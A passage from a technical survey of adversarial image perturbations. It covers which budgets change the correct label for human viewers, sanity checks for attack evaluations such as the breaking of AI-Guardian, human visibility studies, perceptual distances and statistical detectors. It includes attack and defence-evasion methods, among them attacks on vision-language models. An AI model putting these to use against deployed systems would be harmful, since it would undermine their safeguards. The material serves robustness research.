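Tramèr and colleagues tested whether changes within the customary MNIST budget, an epsilon of 0.3, preserve the correct digit, as the black-and-white argument suggests. For each of 100 test digits, they searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to guide changes to the original within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

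| Alteration | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Automated, epsilon 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, epsilon 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, epsilon 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, epsilon 0.4 | 88% |

About a quarter of the digits can therefore be changed into other digits within the usual perturbation budget. The true share may be higher because the search algorithm was crude. At a budget of 0.4, a person using an image editor succeeded more than twice as often as the algorithm.

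The same problem affects defences with a mathematical guarantee. One defence came with a proof that it classifies at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under every perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 automated alterations at that budget, the model kept the original label 96% of the time, so it was almost perfect by the usual scoring. But its labels matched the human labels on only 63% of those alterations, and on only 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the model will keep giving the original answer even when the perturbation has made that answer wrong.

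That guarantee also shows that the midpoint argument is weak on its own. If two digits of different classes were within 0.8 of each other in every pixel, no model could be robust on both at 0.4. Since a model can be robust on 87% of the test set, such pairs must be uncommon. On MNIST, the midpoint argument rules out little until epsilon is close to 0.5, but people begin to change their answers by 0.3.

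Training for robustness can make this kind of error more likely. Among the digits that people relabelled at 0.3, an undefended model predicted the new label 33% of the time and an adversarially trained model never did. These results come from a small number of images, but when the researchers trained a series of models against increasing budgets, the models trained with larger budgets also predicted the new label less often. Even models trained for budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

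An ideal measure of perturbation size would place every image with the same correct answer closer to the original than any image with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because anyone who had it could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. The familiar norms are far from this ideal. In one of the paper's illustrations, an l2 perturbation of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

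The smallest perturbation that changes the correct label differs from image to image, so any fixed epsilon will be too small for some images and too large for others. If it is too small, the evaluation leaves out some larger perturbations that a good model should withstand, and if it is too large, the evaluation includes some that should change the model's prediction.

### Training at 16/255

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) call a perturbation Oracle-Invariant if a person would still give the original answer and Oracle-Sensitive if not. On CIFAR-10, they treat every perturbation within 8/255 as Oracle-Invariant. They tried to build a defence for budgets such as 16/255, where both kinds occur. At 32/255, attacks often change a person's answer, so they consider robustness there to be of no practical relevance.

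The way the attacker computes the perturbation matters as much as its size. At 16/255, an image still looks like the original after an attack on an undefended model or a random search that doesn't use gradients. But a gradient attack on an adversarially trained model makes the image look partly like another class, because the model relies on features closer to the ones people use.

Ordinary adversarial training handles this badly. It attacks the model it is training, which makes a picture of a frog start to resemble a deer, and then trains the model to answer "frog". The table shows how raising the training budget affects CIFAR-10 accuracy, in per cent, for two standard methods, PGD training and a variant called TRADES. The 8/255 column uses AutoAttack and the 16/255 column uses another gradient attack, GAMA-PGD.

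| Method and training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 |
| PGD training, 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 |
| TRADES, 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 |

PGD training at the larger perturbation budget raises accuracy at 16/255 by 11 points but lowers clean accuracy by 16 points. TRADES does worse on all three measures, including the one the training targeted.

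Addepalli and colleagues train in the usual way up to a perturbation size of 12/255, then alternate between Oracle-Invariant and Oracle-Sensitive examples. For Oracle-Invariant examples, they add a penalty to the attack that keeps the altered image perceptually similar to the original, as measured by a neural network, and train the model to keep its prediction unchanged. For Oracle-Sensitive examples, they drop the penalty and let the prediction shift partway. The training target is a blend of the model's predictions for the clean image and for a version attacked with a larger perturbation, such as 24/255.

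On a large network, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 to 58.04%, from 56.17% for the best earlier method that used no extra training data. Clean accuracy hardly changed (85.32%, against 85.36% for the earlier method). At 16/255, accuracy rose from 30.87% to 35.31% under two attacks that don't use gradients. The researchers chose these attacks because they rarely change the answer a person would give.

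That last choice makes the result harder to interpret. Under AutoAttack at 16/255, the same model scores only 26.57%, nine points lower. Some of the difference presumably comes from images that no longer match their labels, but some may come from the gradient-free attacks being weaker. Nobody labelled the perturbed images, so the two effects can't be separated. During training, the method also uses the model's own predictions in place of human labels, which would be too expensive.

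Addepalli and colleagues also found that contrast helps explain why the safe budget differs between images. In their examples, low-contrast pictures change class at 16/255, while high-contrast ones keep their class even at 24/255. A smaller perturbation is enough to erase a low-contrast object, such as a faint grey bird against a grey sky.

### Can 8/255 change the answer?

Fort suggests that 8/255, like 16/255, is not perfectly safe. Fort claims that when an attack within this limit beats the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence, the altered image "not infrequently" misleads people in the same way. Fort showed two such images to a lecture audience at EPFL, a Swiss university, in November 2024. One attack had changed the model's answer from "house" to "road" and the other from "sea" to "mountain". Asked to choose from a short list of classes, the audience overwhelmingly agreed with the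 model's new answers.

This is weak evidence for "not infrequently". Two images can show that the effect exists but not how often it occurs, particularly if the speaker picked them for a talk. A short list of classes makes agreement easier, and people in a lecture hall can be swayed by their neighbours. Fort also helped to invent the defence, which looks better if its apparent failures are not counted as errors.

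A proper test would take a random sample of all the successful attacks, including those that look like plain noise. Each person would answer alone and without time pressure, choosing from all 100 classes or "can't tell". A second group would label the clean originals, because a 32×32 photograph can be hard to identify even without added noise. A third group would see images with noise of the same size that wasn't designed to mislead, such as the same perturbation turned upside down. Researchers would report the share of sampled images on which most people chose the model's wrong answer, alongside the same share for the two comparison groups.

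The comparison with undesigned noise matters because a perturbation might just spoil the picture and leave people guessing. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes an experiment designed to rule this out, in which people had to choose between two classes that were both wrong. Spoiling the picture shouldn't favour either class, yet the perturbations pushed people towards the one the attack targeted. But people had little time to look, so the result doesn't show that the correct answer had changed for someone who looks properly.

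In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues come closer to a proper test, though they call theirs small-scale. They trained a CIFAR-10 model that kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time, and asked people to label the attacked images that had fooled it. They estimate that people's accuracy on AutoAttack images levels off near 90%, and attribute the remaining 10% to images that no longer fit their original label.

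If that is right, a sizeable minority of this model's errors at 8/255 should not count as errors. The realistic ceiling for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be human performance, about 90%, and the model would be 16 points below it rather than 26 points below a ceiling of 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to the accuracy of models of many sizes, and these level off near 90% too, even with unlimited computing power and data. The agreement is suggestive, although an extrapolation and a small survey could agree by chance.

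These findings conflict with the common view, shared by Addepalli and colleagues, that perturbations within 8/255 on CIFAR-10 never change a person's answer. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Fort, like Bartoldson and colleagues, attacked unusually robust models, and adversarial examples start to look like another class when the model is robust. On an undefended model, a perturbation of 8/255 looks like noise, so there is little reason to doubt that the model's mistakes are real. Checking the remaining failures by eye therefore matters more for better defended models.

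### Very large budgets as a test of the attack

Every model must fail at an epsilon of 0.5 or more, so a success rate there doesn't measure robustness. It is still useful for checking the attack, because a model that doesn't fail points to a fault in the attack. This check works even though the perturbations change the correct answer. It has to be deliberate and reported as a check, whereas the perturbation limit of up to 160/255 in the "Ensemble everything everywhere" attack was accidental.

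Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks of this kind. The success rate should never fall as epsilon grows, and at high distortion accuracy should drop to the level of guessing. With no limit at all, the attack should succeed every time. (The one exception is a model that gives the same answer to everything.)

When an attack fails these checks, a common cause is gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail on a model even though small harmful perturbations exist. The gradient may be zero, random or misleading, so the attack moves in the wrong direction or doesn't move at all. The model looks robust, but an attacker who finds a harmful perturbation another way will still make it fail.

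Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, used these checks to identify a defence that was likely to fail. AI-Guardian covers part of every image with a secret pattern. Its model is trained to output shuffled class labels when the pattern is present, and the defence then unshuffles them. The original evaluation reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time at an l-infinity distortion of 2.0, which is twice the whole range of pixel values. Carlini calls this "completely impossible". With a distortion of 1.0, an attacker who has neither gradients nor the secret can replace the image with a real one of another class, and a defence that is accurate on clean images will label it as that class.

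In that evaluation, attack success also sometimes fell as epsilon increased, which should not happen. On MNIST, one attack succeeded 20% of the time at an epsilon of 0.75 and less than 10% of the time at 1.0.

The original evaluation did not include an attempt to extract the secret, so Carlini made one. Pixels under the pattern don't affect the output, so changing pixels one at a time reveals where the pattern lies. This takes 785 queries for an MNIST image. Carlini then recovered the shuffling of the labels and the pattern itself in two further steps. Using this information, an attack at 0.25 produced the attacker's chosen class 92% of the time and cut the model's accuracy to zero. The defence was therefore weak at a normal budget, as the strange results at 2.0 had suggested.

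Gradient masking can also appear in a model that nobody tried to defend. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. They attacked 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles with APGD, one of the self-adjusting versions of PGD in AutoAttack, using two losses. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of their classifiers.

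| Classifier | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-20 | Score difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 49.2 | 0 | 45.3 |
| VGG-16 | Score difference | 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Twins | Cross-entropy | 24.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twins | Score difference | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

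When the attack uses cross-entropy, the standard loss, the ResNet-20 appears to become more accurate as epsilon increases, and it still gets 64.4% right at 255/255, where the attacker can change every pixel to any value. By the grey-image argument, accuracy on two equally common classes cannot exceed 50% once epsilon reaches 0.5. Another ResNet-20, trained on an easier set of bubbles, scored 100% at 255/255. Attacks using the score-difference loss reduced both models' accuracy to zero.

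Mahmood and colleagues traced the fault to rounding. The classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to the difference between those probabilities and the correct answer. For one marked bubble, the scores were 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". The probability of "blank" was then about 3 in 10⁴³, which the computer rounded to zero. The probabilities became exactly 1 and 0, matching the correct answer, so the gradient was zero and gave the attack no direction in which to change the image. For a similar-looking bubble with scores of 18.5 and −18.1, the gradient remained nonzero. The other loss avoids the problem by using the difference between the two scores without converting them to probabilities.

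An impossible result at a huge epsilon is a reason to distrust the figures at small ones, but the table also shows that it doesn't prove them wrong. The VGG-16's accuracy rises from zero at 64/255 to 45.3% at 255/255, yet its cross-entropy results at every budget up to 64/255 are almost the same as under the better loss.

An attack's success rate can fall as its perturbation budget grows even when the model doesn't mask gradients. When Mahmood and colleagues printed and scanned their altered bubbles, the ResNet-20's accuracy rose from 96.2% at 16/255 to 99.6% at 32/255. They had computed the perturbations without accounting for the printer and scanner, so a larger perturbation was not necessarily more effective. DEEPSEC may have had a similar problem, because it computed its attacks on undefended models and replayed them on defended ones. Carlini notes that its MNIST attacks succeeded less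 often at 0.6 than at 0.2.

An attack can also pass the checks and still overstate a model's accuracy. With cross-entropy loss, the accuracy of Twins falls to zero at 8/255 and stays there at larger epsilons, as it should. But at 4/255 the same attack puts the model's accuracy 23 points too high, an error that appeared only when the attack was run with a second loss.

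## What people notice at different perturbation sizes

Epsilon measures how much pixel values change, and only a test with people can measure whether they see the change. Papers on attacks nevertheless often call a perturbation "imperceptible" because its epsilon is small. The result of a visibility test depends on the images, the display, how long people look and what they know beforehand, so it should be reported with those conditions.

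### Hit rates, false alarms and d-prime

Zhao and colleagues ran such a test on M-Attack-V2, their attack on vision-language models. Participants saw 25 perturbed and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". At an l-infinity budget of 16/255, they flagged 42% of the perturbed images, averaged over ten groups. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that participants missed the other 58% even though they knew to look for perturbations.

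The 42% is the hit rate, the share of perturbed images that participants flagged. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean images they wrongly flagged. If they had also flagged 42% of the clean images, their answers would not have helped identify the perturbed ones. They labelled 98% of the clean images correctly, so the false-alarm rate was 2%, and 42 of every 44 images they flagged were perturbed.

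Psychologists combine the two rates into a sensitivity index called d-prime, written d′. The underlying model assumes that every image gives the viewer some impression of noisiness, and that the viewer flags an image when this impression passes a threshold. Impressions vary from image to image, but perturbed images seem noisier on average. A cautious viewer sets a high threshold and has few hits and few false alarms, while an eager viewer has many of both. The index measures the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which does not depend on the threshold:

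d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. A hit rate of 42% can go with very different sensitivities. The last column gives the share of images a viewer would label correctly with a neutral threshold, which makes both kinds of error equally common.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Correct with a neutral threshold |
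|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 42% | 0 | 50% |
| 42% | 20% | 0.64 | 63% |
| 42% | 2% | 1.85 | 82% |

The bottom row is the M-Attack-V2 result. Participants could tell perturbed images from clean ones fairly well, but their hit rate was low because they were cautious about flagging images. The model predicts that with a neutral threshold, they would have flagged 82% of the perturbed images and 18% of the clean ones.

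At 8/255, participants flagged 27.4% of the perturbed images and 6.9% of the clean ones. This gives a d′ of 0.88, at which someone with a neutral threshold would classify 67% of the images correctly. These estimates are rough, especially at 16/255, where the false-alarm rate of 2% amounts to half an image out of 25. If the true false-alarm rate were 1%, d′ would be about 2.1, and if it were 4%, about 1.5.

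### Studies with birds and faces

Redgrave and Czajka tested smaller budgets on more people. They recruited 330 participants online and showed each ten bird photographs of 224×224 pixels in five versions: clean and perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations. They flagged most of the images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

Four in five of these images were perturbed, so a participant who flagged every image would have been right 80% of the time and had a perfect hit rate at every budget. Redgrave and Czajka plot the false-alarm rate but don't give the number in their text. Participants almost always missed noise of 1/255, though, and adding that noise should not make an image look cleaner, so they presumably flagged few clean images either. With a hit rate of 80%, d′ would be 2.1 if they flagged 10% of the clean images and 1.7 if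 they flagged 20%. Either value is about twice the sensitivity that Zhao and colleagues' participants showed at the same budget.

In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) perturbed personal photographs so that image generators could not learn to imitate the person in them. They showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs instead of single images, with each original beside its perturbed version, and asked which was perturbed. The volunteers could answer "first", "second" or "both images are the same", and they judged 30 pairs at each budget.

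| Budget | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| 8/255 | 39.2% | 60.8% |
| 16/255 | 11.7% | 88.3% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody could see the perturbation at 4/255 because only 35% of answers were correct, which they treat as chance level for a question with three possible answers. This would follow if people who saw no difference picked an answer at random. But those people had good reason to answer "the same", which was always wrong because every pair contained a perturbed image. If they always did, chance level would be 0%, and people would have spotted the perturbation in about a third of the pairs. A breakdown of the wrong answers would help to settle this, since people who guess between the two images pick the clean one as often as the perturbed one.

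The test had no identical pairs, so it gives no false-alarm rate, but its results still limit the possible values of d′. When people must choose one of two images, the share of correct answers is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of d′/√2. At 8/255, 60.8% of answers were correct. If all the wrong answers were choices of the wrong image, the share correct under forced choice would also be 60.8%. If they were all "the same", and those people would have guessed correctly half the time when forced to choose, it would be 80.4%. These shares put d′ between 0.4 and 1.2. The same reasoning gives 1.7 to 2.2 at 16/255, and at most 0.6 at 4/255.

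The values for M-Attack-V2, 0.88 and 1.85, fall within these ranges. The two studies' raw percentages differ widely (27% and 61% at 8/255, 42% and 88% at 16/255), but mostly because of the tasks and participants' caution, not how visible the perturbations were.

A rating study also found a clear change between 8/255 and 16/255. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), a paper about systems that locate people's joints in pictures, 36 people compared original images with attacked versions. They rated each pair 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw a difference that wasn't annoying, and 3 if the difference was annoying. The average was above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255, so more than half of the ratings were 3. It was below 2 from 1/255 to 8/255, which is harder to interpret because an average of 1.9 could mean that nine people in ten saw a difference. The original was also always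 on the left, so participants knew which image might have been altered.

### Equal epsilon, unequal visibility

Perturbations from different attacks can look very different at the same epsilon. In a second test, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 perturbed images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. They told participants that exactly half of the images were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. The last column gives the average change per pixel value on the 0-to-1 scale, taken from the paper's main comparison of the attacks.

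| Attack | Share of its images picked | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 0.054 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 0.059 |
| M-Attack | 30% | 0.030 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 0.038 |

Participants had to pick half of the images, so the four shares must average 50%, however visible the perturbations were. The shares rank the attacks but do not measure how often people would notice each one. The 32% for M-Attack-V2 is therefore not comparable with the 42% from the first test.

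The ranking is still good evidence that epsilon doesn't determine visibility. Average change accounts for part of the difference, since participants picked the two attacks with larger averages more often. The pattern of the noise must also matter, because participants picked SSA-CWA's images much less often than AnyAttack's even though SSA-CWA changes pixels slightly more.

An attack may also leave much of its budget unused, so viewers see much less noise than epsilon suggests. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) reports a test in which online workers judged whether single face images had been altered. Eleven workers judged each image, and the researchers scored the majority answer. For an attack called NES, the majority was correct on 47% of images at an epsilon of 10 (on the 0-to-255 scale), 64% at 16, 60% at 20 and 68% at 25.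 These figures are surprisingly low for such large budgets, particularly as a majority of eleven is usually more reliable than one person. However, the average magnitude of the perturbation rose only from 4.5 to 6.6 as epsilon rose from 10 to 25.

Other norms have the same weakness. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values, so a few large changes can have the same l1 size as many small ones. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited how much an l1 attack could change any single value. The attacks remained nearly as successful, but in the median case the largest change fell by 80%. At the same l1 size, the limited perturbations still had lower peaks and covered more of the image.

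People's judgments of similarity also match each other better than they match the l1 norm. In an experiment reported in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 people saw an image with up to 20 altered versions and picked the five closest to the original. On average, their selections differed from one another by less than one image, but differed by more than one image from the five versions with the smallest changes by l1 norm.

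Perturbations that are large by any of these norms can still look natural. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes attacks that recolour an image or change its texture. Participants saw the original and the altered image together for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the recoloured image 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell which was real. The test measured how realistic the images looked, not whether people noticed the changes, since a person can see that two pictures have different colours without knowing which is the original.

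### Why the results disagree at 8/255

At 8/255, participants flagged over 80% of the perturbed bird photographs but only 27% of the M-Attack-V2 images. Much of this gap arose because participants were cautious about flagging the M-Attack-V2 images. With a neutral threshold, they would have flagged about 67%. The rest of the gap is probably due to a difference in sensitivity. No study varied the viewing conditions one at a time, so the explanations below are plausible but untested.

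The bird study gave people more help than the face-recognition study. Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants a clean image and one perturbed at 8/255, then another clean image and one perturbed at 1/255 to warn them that the noise could be faint. Each participant also saw every bird in five versions, which gave them practice and let them compare the versions. In the face-recognition study, the example of an attacked face had an epsilon of 50. Workers who expected noise that heavy may have overlooked fainter noise.

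People did no better with pairs of faces than with single bird photographs, even though seeing the original beside the altered image should make the task easier by letting viewers compare the two region by region. How the images were displayed therefore can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

Short viewing times make perturbations harder to notice. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), 50 people saw two images one after the other for a tenth of a second each and judged whether they were identical. Half of the pairs were identical, and accuracy was 51%, practically chance, for a perturbation of size 1 on that paper's own scale. The scale makes this result hard to compare with the l-infinity studies, and the result may not apply to someone who can study a picture at leisure. Neither Zhao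 and colleagues nor Redgrave and Czajka mention a time limit.

Resolution and display size determine how fine the noise looks. An image 8 cm wide on a screen 60 cm away spans about 7.6 degrees of the visual field. If the image is 224 pixels wide, it has 29 pixels per degree, and a person with normal vision can distinguish about 60. Noise that changes from one pixel to the next is therefore coarse enough to see. A photograph 1,024 pixels wide at the same size has 134 pixels per degree, so neighbouring changes blur together and partly cancel. Xu and colleagues used high-resolution face photographs, which may be why people found a perturbation of 8/255 harder to see on faces than on birds.

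How visible a change is also depends on the content of the image. Engineers who design image compression use models of the "just-noticeable difference", the smallest change that people can see at each point of an image. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) uses such models to decide where an attack should put its changes, and lists three effects that the models take into account. Luminance sensitivity means that the visibility of a change depends on the brightness around it. Contrast masking means that strong local contrast hides noise, so the same change is easier to see in clear sky than in foliage. Frequency masking means that a pattern hides other patterns of similar fineness. Bird photographs often have a plain or blurred background, where noise stands out.

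An attacker can exploit masking by confining the noise to busy areas. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) does this with a mask that selects regions of high entropy, where pixel values vary unpredictably. The paper also notes that visible artifacts appear when an attack has to work reliably on a robust network. Visibility results for perturbations computed against one model may therefore not apply to those computed against another.

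A shared procedure would make such studies easier to compare. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) proposes a 13-minute online test that begins with a check for colour blindness. Participants then see six pairs of images and have to identify the modified one in at least five. Only those who pass go on to the main part, which mixes 50 attacked images with unmodified ones and includes six attention checks. The early checks screen out people who can't see the relevant differences or don't understand the task, but they also leave a group that is better at spotting changes than the general public. Researchers can use the responses to unmodified images to calculate a false-alarm rate, which several of the studies above lack.

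### Perceptual distances: SSIM and LPIPS

Tests with people are slow, so many papers report a computed distance that is meant to track human perception. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two images window by window. For windows x and y with average brightness μ, variance σ² and covariance σ_xy, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable in dark or flat areas. The score for the whole image is the average over windows, and identical images score 1.

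SSIM captures some contrast masking. Suppose an attack adds or subtracts 8 from every pixel of a window, in a zero-mean pattern unrelated to the picture. For the same l-infinity size, SSIM falls to about 0.63 in a smooth window whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 5, but only to 0.98 in a textured window with a standard deviation of 40.

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, uses a neural network instead of a formula for contrast. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, describe the steps. Both images go through an image classifier, which produces a list of activations (internal outputs) for every position at each layer. The method scales each list to length one, divides by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and joins all the lists into a single long one, φ(x). The distance is then

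d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Identical images have a distance of zero. The original version also weights the activations to match human judgements.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well this distance predicts what people see. Participants saw two images for a second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then judged whether the images were the same. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on seven attacks, each at three sizes, and included identical pairs, which people called different 4.1% of the time. LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different, and did better than the l2 norm or SSIM.

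This correlation strongly supports using LPIPS to compare types of attack. The support for using it to judge a single image is weaker, because the correlation is between averages for each attack and size, which hide any image on which people and LPIPS disagree.

Several recent papers report both LPIPS and SSIM for l-infinity attacks. A larger LPIPS or a smaller SSIM means more distortion. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors of AI-generated images, using 256×256-pixel crops. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) changed how confident a model appeared without changing its answer. *VIP* (2025) describes an attack meant to protect visual information from vision-language models, with results for BLIP2-T5 and Instruct-BLIP.

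| Source | Budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| *VIP*, both models | 20/255 | 0.039 | 0.94 |
| *VIP*, BLIP2-T5 | 51/255 | 0.175 | 0.804 |
| *VIP*, Instruct-BLIP | 51/255 | 0.387 | 0.638 |

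Distortion rises steadily with epsilon within the RAID data, but not across papers. The *VIP* attack at 20/255 has an LPIPS about a sixth of RAID's at 16/255, and at 51/255 its LPIPS is more than twice as high for one target model as for the other. With no l-infinity limit, the attack on BLIP2-T5 had an LPIPS of 0.097, lower than at 51/255. Small differences between papers mean little because the papers used different images and LPIPS depends on the network that supplies the activations, but these factors can't explain the differences within *VIP*.

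Neither measure comes with a threshold below which people see nothing, so Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call any of their perturbations imperceptible, even at 8/255. They say a lower LPIPS shows only that the measured distortion is lower. LPIPS also varies widely between images. At 16/255, its standard deviation in their data is 0.13, more than half the average.

Comparisons with everyday image processing can also mislead, because changes with similar LPIPS may not be equally noticeable. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that their perturbation had a slightly smaller LPIPS than cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it (0.067 against 0.074). Most people would never notice such a crop, but noise with the same LPIPS may look like grain. LPIPS compares activations position by position, so it is affected by a slight shift of the whole picture, which people tend to ignore. The perturbation's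 LPIPS is large compared with that of near-lossless JPEG compression (0.006). Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the perturbation as perceptible on a minority of items.

An attacker can also optimise against a computed distance. Laidlaw and colleagues built attacks that do as much damage as possible within an LPIPS limit. Such an attack could exploit any change that people see but LPIPS scores as small, so a low LPIPS is least trustworthy when the attack was designed to achieve it.

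### The range in which noise becomes visible

The viewer studies suggest that perturbations become gradually more noticeable between about 4/255 and 16/255, with no single threshold. At 1/255 and 2/255, people mostly miss the perturbation even when they are looking for it. At 4/255 the evidence conflicts, since participants flagged most of the bird photographs but had little or no success with faces. At 8/255, people who look for the noise do better than chance in all three studies that allow an estimate of d′, but the estimates range from below 1 to about 2. At 16/255, d′ is close to 2 for both faces and M-Attack-V2, so attentive viewers can usually detect the noise. The low scores in the face-recognition study are consistent with this, because the average change there was far below the budget.

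These ranges apply to attentive people who know that some images are perturbed. An unsuspecting person scrolling past a picture would presumably notice less, but none of these studies tested that. They also did not measure how often people notice perturbations at a given l-infinity budget on 32×32 CIFAR-10 images, where 8/255 is the customary limit.

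## What automatic detectors pick up at different sizes

A perturbation is detectable if an automatic test can tell perturbed inputs from clean ones at a stated false-alarm rate, which depends on the test as much as on epsilon. A program can detect noise too faint for people to see by adding up tiny changes across thousands of pixels. It can also miss noise that any viewer would notice, because it checks for something else or has no check for noise. An ordinary image classifier, for example, returns a label no matter how grainy the picture is.

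### An idealised energy test

Suppose a detector has an exact copy of the clean picture without camera noise. The noise in each pixel value is independent and normally distributed, with a known standard deviation σ. An attack adds +ε or −ε to each of the d pixel values, with independent random signs. The detector subtracts the clean copy from the picture it receives and sums the squares of the remaining values to get the total energy.

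Without an attack, the energy averages dσ² and has a standard deviation of σ²√(2d). The attack raises the average by dε². In standard deviations, that shift is

dε² / (σ²√(2d)) = √(d/2) × ε²/σ²

The table gives the shift for camera noise with a standard deviation of 5/255.

| Epsilon | 32×32 colour image | 224×224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.6 | 11 |
| 2/255 | 6.3 | 44 |
| 4/255 | 25 | 176 |
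| 8/255 | 100 | 702 |

A threshold 2.3 standard deviations above the clean average gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. On the larger image, this test would detect nearly every attack at 1/255, a size that people almost always missed in the bird study. An attack of this size raises the overall noise only from 5 steps to √26, or about 5.1. On the smaller image, the same threshold would detect fewer than one attack in four at 1/255 but nearly all of them at 2/255.

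Doubling epsilon quadruples the shift, while doubling the number of pixels multiplies it by only 1.4. Pooling images has the same effect as adding pixels. *USAD* (2026) describes a statistical test for groups of adversarial images, with 50 images per group in one experiment. In the idealised case, pooling 50 attacked images of 32×32 pixels would raise the shift at an epsilon of 1/255 from 1.6 to 11. This only works if every image in the group has been attacked.

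Real detectors don't have a copy of the clean picture, so they have to distinguish noise from feathers, foliage and fabric. They also have to estimate the camera's noise level. If it were 5.1 steps instead of 5, clean images would have the same average energy as images attacked at 1/255, so the estimate would need to be accurate to within 2%. At 8/255 the overall noise rises to 9.4 steps, and a rough estimate would be enough. Larger perturbations therefore help detection even more when the noise level is uncertain.

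An attacker computes the noise from the image and the model, so its signs are neither random nor independent. This structure can help a detector that looks for the right pattern, but it also means the formula doesn't predict how well any real detector will do.

### A test that needs no clean copy

*A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (Kumar, 2018) describes a test that doesn't need a clean copy of the image. It uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a grid of pixel values into a sum of simple patterns, each with a weight called a singular value. In a typical picture, a few weights are large and the rest are close to zero. Noise changes the small weights by a much larger proportion than the large ones, so the test measures the small ones.

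1. Using clean training images, find the point in the list of weights from which they are at most 1% of the largest weight in 95% of images.
2. For each training image, square the weights from that point on and add them up. Note the 5th and 95th percentiles of these totals.
3. Flag any new image whose total falls outside that range.

By design, the test flags about 10% of clean images. For small perturbations, the change in the total grows with the square of epsilon, as in the energy test.

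On MNIST, the test flagged every attacked image for three attacks at sizes 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 90% at 0.01 and 0.03, 88% to 89% at 0.1, and 78% to 81% at 0.3. The square rule doesn't explain this decline, but 0.3 is too large for the small-perturbation assumption Kumar uses to derive the rule.

The test failed at an epsilon of 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a fortieth of the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, so the failure would not matter for saved images. The jump from 0.0001 to 0.01 in the experiments is a more important gap, because it leaves out 1/255 and 2/255.

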